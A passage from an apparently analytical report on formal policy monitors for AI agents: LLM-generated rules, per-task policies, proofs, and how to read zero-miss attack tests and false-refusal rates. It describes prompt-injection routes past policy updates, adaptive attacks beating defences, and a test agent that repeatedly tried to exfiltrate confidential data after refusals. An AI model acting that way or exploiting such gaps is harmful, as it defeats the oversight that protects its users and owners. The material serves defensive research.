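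The criterion compares the policy with the text, but the text may already be wrong. The office's first rule was a perfect translation of "refuse email to any address outside the company". The owners had made their mistake earlier, when they expressed a wish about documents as a sentence about email, so improving the translation would not have stopped the folder link.

### Translating a rulebook

Writing formal policies by hand takes a long time. The developers of *Tether* recall that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took the security community around five years. Many designers therefore ask a language model to write the rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* permits this but warns that the model may leave out a clause, add a rule that the text doesn't support, or misstate a condition. It recommends two checks before anyone uses the result:

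- **Coverage:** every relevant requirement in the text has at least one formal rule.
- **Faithfulness:** the requirements that a rule claims to express actually justify it.

A check may fail because the text was ambiguous, not because the model made a mistake. In that case, the text's authors have to decide what they meant.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, had a language model translate 372 statements about who may do what into Rego, a widely used policy language. With a single prompt, 15.3% of the policies were correct. A longer procedure raised this to 50.3%. It extracted each statement's subject, action, resource and conditions, compared them with an approved list of terms, and then repaired and tested the code.

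A policy counted as correct only if it compiled, followed the style rules, and passed tests of both permitted and forbidden requests. Many of the failures are harmless because nobody can deploy a policy that doesn't compile. The dangerous failures are policies that run normally, and Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy describe four common kinds.

| Error | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A prohibition gets no rule of its own | The default refuses the request, but a broader permission elsewhere can let it through |
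| A condition such as "for their team" disappears | The permission covers every team |
| "The assigned nurse" becomes anyone with the role of nurse | Nurses can open the records of patients they don't treat |
| The policy has no default refusal | A request that matches no rule gets no answer, which some programs treat as permission |

All four make the policy more permissive than the text. The model handled 37.5% of the prohibitions correctly with the single prompt and 87.5% with the longer procedure. These percentages would fit a group of eight statements, so they are rough indications at best. The paper also claims that its safeguards reduced such errors to zero, which doesn't match the 87.5%. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that a policy that passes the tests may still differ from its author's intent in untested cases.

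Back-translation is a further safeguard: software turns each rule back into ordinary language and compares it with the original sentence. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tested this on 650 deliberately inserted errors. The better of two language models found 94.6% of them and the other 85.1%. In 120 cases the rule covered too much, for example a whole patient record where the sentence mentioned only the patient's MID (apparently an identifier). The check found 109 of these.

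Back-translation can test whether a rule matches the original requirement, but it cannot detect a requirement that has no rule, because there is nothing to translate back. This limitation mattered when the researchers examined real translations instead of inserted errors. The software's most common mistake was to record a permission or duty only as a relationship between two things, which gave the language model no rule to check. A separate structural check flagged 11 such sentences, and 10 were errors.

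### Rules written from examples of danger

A language model can also write rules from descriptions of what might go wrong. *AgentSpec* (2025) presents a rule language for agents in which each rule specifies an event, the conditions to check, and what to do if they hold. Its developers gave OpenAI's o1 model 75 of 750 risky programming scenarios as examples, and tested the resulting 25 rules on the rest. The rules caught 87.26% of the risky code. They missed some of it because they protected the files in the examples but not similar files elsewhere.

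A model wrote rules for an agent that controls a robotic arm, and some were too strict while others were too permissive. When asked to prevent unsafe pouring, it wrote a rule that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Its rule for keeping unsuitable objects off the stove failed to exclude a kettle full of wine.

The miss rate for the robot rules is unclear. The paper reports that they stopped 95.56% of risky cases, but it also calls this figure precision, which normally means the share of interventions that were justified. It gives a recall of 70.96%, which would normally be the share of risky cases caught. The rules therefore missed about 4% or about 29% of risky cases, depending on which figure is the share caught.

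In a third test, on self-driving software, the generated rules prevented five of eight traffic violations. One rule that should have limited the car's speed in fog or rain applied only to the fast lane.

The developers' hand-written rules did better, stopping every hazardous robot task in the same dataset. But the developers had written them from detailed descriptions of the risks, so the comparison doesn't show that people would do better with risks nobody has described to them.

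### A new policy for every task

Rules written in advance can't cover every request. *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) presents Conseca, in which a language model writes a new policy for each task and an ordinary program enforces it. The model bases the policy on the user's request and on information the developer trusts, such as file names and colleagues' addresses. The model doesn't read incoming mail, so instructions planted in a message can't influence the policy.

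In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to answer any urgent work emails. The generated policy allows email only to work addresses, forbids deleting anything, and requires the word "urgent" in the subject line. The last condition is easy to check, but it isn't what the user meant, since it excludes urgent messages that don't use the word and includes many that use it but could wait.

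Conseca's developers describe two basic limits. The policies can only be as good as the model's understanding of the user's preferences and social norms. Because the model reads only trusted information, it also can't predict what the agent will need for a request to carry out, say, the tasks in a manager's email.

They tested Conseca on 20 file and email tasks. The agent completed an average of 12.0 with Conseca and 14.0 with no policy. With Conseca, it refused a planted request to forward security emails, except when the user had told it to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The results, which the paper calls preliminary, don't include an error rate for the policies themselves.

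*Progent* (2025) describes a similar system that can change its policy during a task. Suppose a user asks the office assistant to send the price list to the customer who wrote this morning. At first the policy has to allow email to any address, because the customer's address is in a message the assistant hasn't read. Once the assistant has read the message, the language model can narrow the policy to that address.

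By then the model has also read whatever else was in the message, so Progent checks each change with a solver, a program that decides questions of formal logic. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any other change needs approval. If a planted instruction caused the model to add permission for folder sharing, the solver would detect the expansion. But if the instruction caused it to enter the attacker's address instead of the customer's, the solver would accept the change, because allowing one address is still narrower than allowing all of them. The solver compares the new policy only with the old one, not with what the user wanted.

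In tests with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the developers had set it to approve every expansion of the policy. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, the share fell to zero. The reviewer had few decisions to make, since only 6% of the changes were expansions. On ASB, another benchmark of planted instructions, generated policies reduced successful attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%, and handwritten rules reduced them to zero.

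Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions seemed relevant to the user's task. Progent's developers think even a person would struggle to recognise these tools without knowing beforehand which ones to trust. The hand-written rules presumably contained that knowledge, so their advantage probably came more from better information than from better drafting.

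All these figures measure how often attacks succeeded, not how often the policies were wrong. A policy that allows too much counts as a failure only if one of the benchmark's attacks exploits the extra permissions.

*Progent* acknowledges that a user who gives an ambiguous task or approves the wrong expansion can undo the protection. An independent review, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), objects that Progent's deterministic guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete rules, and that its updates depend on a language model ignoring malicious instructions. The solver partly addresses the objection about updates, since a misled model can't expand the policy unnoticed, but it doesn't address whether people wrote the rules correctly and completely.

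### What a proof about the policy adds

The Lean proofs in *Tether* cover permitted action sequences of any length, while tests cover only the cases somebody thought to try. Policy writers describe a bad state, and a language model tries to prove that no permitted sequence leads to it. If one does, the model searches for it, and the writers can see from the counterexample what their rules permit.

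The policy in *Tether*'s experiments has 24 rules plus lists of exceptions, and the developers proved that it preserves seven invariants. One is that secret data never leaves the local machines, and that sensitive data, the next category, goes only to those machines or to the application's own services. A person can review seven statements like this more easily than 24 interacting rules. The developers also proved general facts about their policy language, such as that the order of the rules makes no difference and that adding a permissive rule can't cancel another rule's refusal. Someone writing a policy who relies on these facts has fewer ways to make a mistake.

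Such a proof would have helped the office only if the owners chose the right invariant. If they described the bad state as "an outsider has access to a confidential document", the search would find a one-step counterexample, in which the assistant shares the folder by link, and the owners would learn that they needed another rule. If they described it as "the assistant has emailed a confidential document to an outsider", the proof would succeed while the folder was still open to anyone with the link, because the owners would have repeated the rule's mistake in the invariant.

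Even the first invariant would not reveal the problem if the formal model had no action for sharing a folder. The proof would also assume that the document labels are correct. Lean can prove that a policy satisfies its stated invariants, but people still have to decide whether those are the right invariants and whether the formal model includes every action that matters.

*Tether*'s experimental policy allows any action that no rule forbids. If the authors overlook a dangerous action when they write the rules and the invariants, the monitor will permit that action and the proof will still be valid.

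### The same wrong answer every time

*ToolGuardian* compares three ways of applying one policy to the same facts: logic rules, a hand-coded scoring program and a language model. In its first experiment, each method judged 16 tools, eight harmless and eight malicious versions with unchanged descriptions. All three methods used the descriptions and observations of the tools running, and rejected six of the malicious tools and none of the harmless ones, an accuracy of 88%.

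Adding an analysis of each tool's source code had limited benefit. The logic rules and the language model caught a seventh malicious tool but also rejected two harmless ones. The scoring program caught all eight but rejected five harmless ones. The source code showed powers, such as running commands, that legitimate administrative tools need as much as malicious ones do, so the extra information couldn't settle how much power the policy should allow.

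In a second experiment, the three methods decided whether to allow tool calls in 20 scenarios, eight of which combined several steps, and all three were right every time. The developers had designed the scenarios and the rules together, and they present the perfect score as evidence that the programs implement the policy, not that the policy would cover real use.

They then removed the rules about combinations of steps from the scoring program. The program was still deterministic and gave the right answer in all 12 single-step scenarios, but it allowed four combinations that it should have blocked.

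ToolGuardian notes that determinism does not guarantee correctness. A deterministic monitor that makes a wrong decision will repeat it whenever the case recurs. The paper recommends independently written scenarios and mutation tests, in which testers deliberately damage a rule to see whether the test suite detects the change.

### Rules narrow enough to be exact

A formal rule can still be useful even if it expresses only part of what its authors want. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that people can inspect an explicit policy, trace each decision to a stated rule, and analyse the policy without relying only on known attacks. For some constraints, the rule also comes very close to what its authors intended.

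A cap on payments is the clearest case. Suppose a company wants its procurement agent to pay out at most $50,000 a day. The monitor adds up the day's payments and refuses any that would push the total over the limit. The company has to settle a few details, such as exchange rates and whether a refund restores part of the allowance, but nobody needs to judge what an amount means. The wording still matters, because a limit of $50,000 on each invoice would let the agent pay ten invoices of $49,000 in one day.

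The cap doesn't prevent fraud, since a forged invoice for $9,000 would still pass. But if every payment goes through the monitor with the correct amount, the company knows the most it can lose in a day, whatever the attack. It can set the cap at an amount it can afford to lose, without having to define fraud.

Constraints differ in what it takes to decide a case.

| Constraint | What decides a case | Likely gap |
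|---|---|---|
| Pay out at most $50,000 a day | A sum of recorded amounts | Small |
| Never push code to the main branch | The branch that the operation changes | Small |
| Send no confidential documents to outsiders | Labels and a directory that people maintain | Depends on how well they maintain them |
| Answer only urgent emails | A reader's judgment | Large |
| Share nothing sensitive | A judgment about the content, the recipient and the moment | Large |

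The first two rules use terms that already have definite values. The third becomes exact once somebody keeps the necessary records, but any mistake in those records carries over to the rule. No record can settle what the last two mean. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, formal policy languages cannot express terms such as "sensitive" and "harmful" because their meaning depends on context.

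The owners of the office can't turn "share nothing sensitive" into an exact rule, but they can replace it with one. They could let the assistant that answers customers open only the files in a single folder, and let only one named employee add files to it. The monitor can check whether a file is in the folder. Someone who knows the document still has to judge whether it is sensitive, but only once, before any customer asks. If that employee adds the wrong price list, the assistant can send it to every customer who writes in, and the monitor won't block it because the file is in the folder.

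## What do tests with zero missed attacks show, and what does zero cost?

The owners of the office could test their monitor by attacking it. Suppose they try 48 attacks and the monitor refuses them all. Published evaluations report perfect scores like this. How much such a score means depends largely on who wrote the attacks and whether the attackers could learn from a refusal.

### Two perfect scores

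*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a system that blocked all 48 attacks in the paper's tests, along with 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The system intercepts each tool call before it runs and extracts all the text in the arguments, including deeply nested text. It compares this text with 22 patterns typical of attacks and checks the call against written policies, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide.

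The developers assembled the attacks themselves from earlier benchmarks and techniques catalogued by OWASP, a nonprofit that tracks software security risks. Six of the seven attack categories match types of pattern that AEGIS looks for, and the seventh tests whether it finds deeply nested text. No attacker studied a refusal and tried again. The test therefore shows that AEGIS catches the kinds of attack its developers designed it to catch. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS may miss new variants, and they exclude calls that bypass the software library it uses to intercept the agent.

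*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports zero successful attacks and zero wrongful refusals for a system called ePCA. ePCA translates each proposed action into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, together with the current state and a fixed set of rules. If the three contradict each other, ePCA refuses the action.

In the main test, an agent with a daily limit of 500 yuan tries to pay out 600. Thirty attack tasks encourage it to split the payment, and thirty others push it to change the limit or raise its own permissions. Another thirty tasks are legitimate payments. The researchers generated all ninety tasks with a script. They tested six language models, but one produced no valid runs.

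The models could respond to refusals over several turns, but they could use only a few listed tools. The rules covered everything relevant that those tools could do, so no attack could involve a kind of action the rules did not cover. The paper also proves separately that both kinds of attack must fail, so the test mainly checks whether the program behaves as the proof predicts.

A perfect score on this test can be weak evidence of a guarantee. The test also included a comparison system that used a language model to judge each action, and nobody claims a guarantee for it. In the runs with Qwen3-Max, it also stopped all 60 attacks and allowed every legitimate payment. In the runs with Kimi K2.5, it stopped only 43% of the attacks.

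A second scenario is closer to a real attack. Kimi K2.5 spent 12 rounds trying to move confidential data from an internal network to the internet. It changed its approach after each refusal and managed to read the data by legitimate means. But doing so marked the session, and the rules barred marked sessions from the public network. The model eventually concluded that its task was impossible and stopped. This demonstration is useful but consists of a single run.

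Wu and colleagues describe their experiments as illustrations, not statistical evidence. Their guarantee depends on much the same conditions as David and colleagues' does: complete mediation, accurate descriptions of actions, and rules that nobody can alter. They also warn that an agent can exploit any gap in the rules.

### What 48 successes can establish

Suppose the attacks in a test were a random sample of those the monitor will face, and each was an independent trial. If the monitor misses a fraction p of such attacks, the chance of seeing no misses in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

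p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

For 48 attacks, the bound is about 6%. A monitor that missed 6% of attacks would still get a perfect score in about one in twenty such tests. The table gives the bound for several test sizes.

| Attacks without a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 2 (AEGIS's data-theft category) | 78% |
| 48 (all of AEGIS's attacks) | 6.1% |
| 60 (ePCA's attacks with one model) | 4.9% |
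| 344 (the replayed attacks that *Tether* blocked) | 0.9% |
| About 3,000 | 0.1% |

The owners of the office care mostly about data theft, but AEGIS's test included only two such attacks. Even a random sample of two would rule out very little.

The true bounds are probably weaker than the table suggests, because the trials weren't independent. Eleven of AEGIS's attacks try to insert unwanted commands into a database query. If one pattern catches all eleven, they are closer to one trial than to eleven.

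### Attackers choose their inputs

The larger problem is that the statistical bound assumes random sampling, so it describes the average miss rate over a population of attacks. Suppose a monitor makes the wrong decision on one in a million possible attacks. A test of 3,000 random attacks would have only a 0.3% chance of finding the gap. But an attacker who finds it can use it every time, so the miss rate against that attacker is 100%.

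*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules). Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The defences ranged from special prompts to extra training of the model, so these success rates don't carry over to exact checks on tool calls. But a fixed list of attacks can't show how any defence, including an exact check, will hold up against someone who studies it.

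Nasr and colleagues note that security researchers usually deal with this by proving a claim about every attacker who satisfies certain assumptions. David and colleagues' theorem has this form because it covers every finite sequence of proposed events. The ePCA theorem also has this form, and its proof uses a similar induction. If ePCA's assumptions hold, its result of zero missed attacks follows from the proof, and more successful trials would not strengthen the theorem.

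Tests are still useful for checking whether the program matches the theorem and whether the assumptions hold. A single missed attack shows that something is wrong. The owners of the office would learn more from giving an outsider a month to try to get a document past the monitor than from testing thousands more attacks on a list.

A recent result seems to rule out such guarantees. In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a mathematical proof by its senior scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev counts policy engines that check an agent's actions as guardrails, though his theorem is about prompts.

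The proof appears to establish less than this. It shows that the checker can't prove that every program that outputs a certain forbidden prompt is longer than a given length. That limit concerns how far the prompt can be compressed, and a guardrail can block the prompt without proving anything about its compression. A guardrail that refuses every prompt, for example, is finite and misses no forbidden prompts.

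The practical argument in the same work is stronger. A harmful request can be worded in countless ways, so a filter that has to interpret text will probably always have gaps. NIST therefore recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating regularly, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

### The cost of wrong refusals

The easiest way to miss no attacks is to refuse every action. *Intrusion Detection Errors*, a set of university lecture slides, notes that it is easy to build an intrusion detector that catches every attack, or one that never raises a false alarm, but hard to build one that does both. A count of the attacks a system missed therefore means little without a count of the legitimate actions it wrongly refused.

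The effect of AEGIS's 1.2% false-positive rate depends on how rare attacks are. If an organisation's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 5 are harmful, a monitor that wrongly blocks 1.2% of the rest would block about 120 harmless actions a day.

- **Wrong refusals:** 1.2% of 9,995, or about 120 a day.
- **Right refusals:** at most 5 a day.
- **Share of refusals that are right:** at most 5 out of 125, or 4%.

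For half its refusals to be right, the monitor could wrongly block only 0.05% of harmless actions, or one in 2,000. The 1.2% is also uncertain, because six errors in 500 calls are compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 2.6%, or roughly 40 to 260 wrong refusals a day.

All six of AEGIS's errors had the same cause: legitimate database queries that used "or" to combine conditions, which resembled a known attack. An agent that never queries a database would avoid these errors, but they might be constant for an agent that mostly queries databases. The developers can make an exception for a particular tool. This is an advantage of written rules, since a learned detector's mistakes are often hard to trace to a cause. But the exception removes the protection against real attacks of that form.

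Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) explains why people tend to misjudge such figures. Its first example is a medical test that is 99% accurate, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

He then considered a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless records, 66% of its alarms are real. If the false alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real. Catching fewer intrusions makes much less difference. At the lower false alarm rate, 58% of the alarms are still real even if the detector catches only 70% of intrusions.

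Axelsson's detector only alerts a person, whereas a monitor that refuses actions protects the system even if nobody is paying attention. Its wrong refusals block legitimate work, as they did under FORGE's provenance policy. They also pressure the owners to loosen the rules or switch the monitor off.

### When a person has to decide

AEGIS sends some high-risk calls to a reviewer, who sees the tool, its arguments and the reasons for concern. The reviewer has five minutes to allow or block the call while the agent waits. If one reviewer had to decide all 125 daily refusals in the example, a new one would arrive about every four minutes of an eight-hour day. The right decision would be to allow the call 24 times out of 25. A reviewer who got into the habit of allowing calls would turn attacks that the monitor had caught into missed attacks.

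Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms. He relied on studies of control rooms in places like power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. He also cited advice from 1948 that an intruder should try to get past an alarm during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

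This evidence is old and comes from other kinds of work. A reviewer who can read the exact command may do better than an operator who hears a buzzer, or worse if the command is long and technical. The evidence is a good reason to ask an agent's reviewer few questions, but it doesn't show how many the reviewer can handle.

### Checks that help the agent succeed

Refusals don't always reduce how much work an agent completes. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested this on the airline tasks of τ²-Bench, where an agent handles bookings under a written policy. The tools carry out any correctly formed request without returning an error, even if the policy forbids it. In 78% of the failures with GPT-4o mini, the smaller of the study's two models, the agent left the database in a wrong state and no tool reported an error.

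The researchers added four checks that read the database before each change and refuse any change that breaks a rule. They ran each of the 50 tasks five times with the checks and five times without them. With the checks, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the share of tasks it completed in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. In a second experiment with 15 new runs per task, the success rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

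Success improved because the benchmark scores a task by the database's final state. A forbidden cancellation makes the task fail, whereas a refusal lets the agent look for a permitted solution. In the 26 tasks where a check refused an action, the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance.

To see whether the refusals were right, Reddy and colleagues compared them with the correct solution to each task.

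| Check | Refusals | Right refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel only bookings that are eligible | 161 | 161 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Charge for baggage according to the allowance | 42 | 2 |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

The baggage check was deterministic but nearly always wrong. When the researchers removed each of the five checks in turn, the success rate fell only without the cancellation check and rose without any of the others. The improvement therefore seems to come from one exact rule rather than from checks in general.

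Across the whole table, 80% of refusals were right, compared with 4% in the example of 10,000 actions. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks, which often tempt the agent to break the rules. In a workplace where violations are rare, a check that sometimes refuses acceptable actions would be wrong in a much larger share of its refusals. If the cancellation check never refuses an eligible booking, all its refusals would still be right, however rare violations are.

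The result may not extend far beyond this setting. The researchers wrote and tested the checks on the same 50 tasks. Each refusal came with a reason, which may account for some of the improvement. When they tried similar checks on retail tasks, where the tools already refuse forbidden changes, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, largely because of a bug in a check. With GPT-5.2, a stronger model, success on the airline tasks rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that test.

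The checks also let an action through if they fail to run, as Claude Code's sandbox does by default, so a bug can cause a missed violation.

### Adding a detector to the rules

Learned detectors have different weaknesses. Axelsson describes an older version of the same contrast. Systems that look for known signs of attack can miss new attacks, as antivirus scanners can. Systems that learn what is normal and flag anything unusual may notice new attacks, and also abuse of legitimate permissions that is hard to write a rule against. But an attacker can gradually train such a system to treat an attack as normal. Researchers proposed combining the two methods as early as 1988.

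In the office, the rules can't stop the assistant from sending customers the wrong price list if an employee has put it in the approved folder. A detector that had learned what customers usually receive might flag the file as unusual, but it might also miss a forbidden email that the rules would certainly block. Sentinel's 37 misses showed that rules can have gaps even when every fact is available, so adding a detector could still help.

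The safest way to combine them is to let an action through only if both allow it. Let R be the set of actions that the rules allow at a given moment and D the set that the detector allows. The system then allows only actions in R ∩ D, and

R ∩ D ⊆ R.

The system still refuses any action the rules forbid, even if an attacker controls every answer the detector gives. The induction in the proof by David and colleagues also still holds, because every action that runs has passed the rules. This requires that the detector can't change the rules, the action or the record of past actions. If the detector breaks down, the owners can fall back on the rules alone without losing the guarantee. But the guarantee covers only safety properties, because an extra refusal can still reveal a secret.

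The combination also adds the detector's wrong refusals to those of the rules. If the detector wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, the organisation with 10,000 actions a day could have another 100 wrong refusals a day. The detector could also cause delays. In Wu and colleagues' test, the language-model judge took about 15 seconds per decision, which would add up to about 42 hours for every 10,000 actions. The logic solver took less than a millisecond, although that figure leaves out the rest of the process. It would make sense to use the detector only where a mistake would be serious. If it checked only messages to outsiders, and there were 200 of those a day, it would cause about two wrong refusals a day.

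Some designs give a model more authority than this. Hong and colleagues point out that several guardrails meant to be deterministic use language models to write or apply their rules, which makes the model part of the trusted computing base. A detector also becomes part of it if it can overrule a refusal. The system then allows any action that either the rules or the detector would allow (R ∪ D), so an attacker who fools the detector can get a forbidden action approved.
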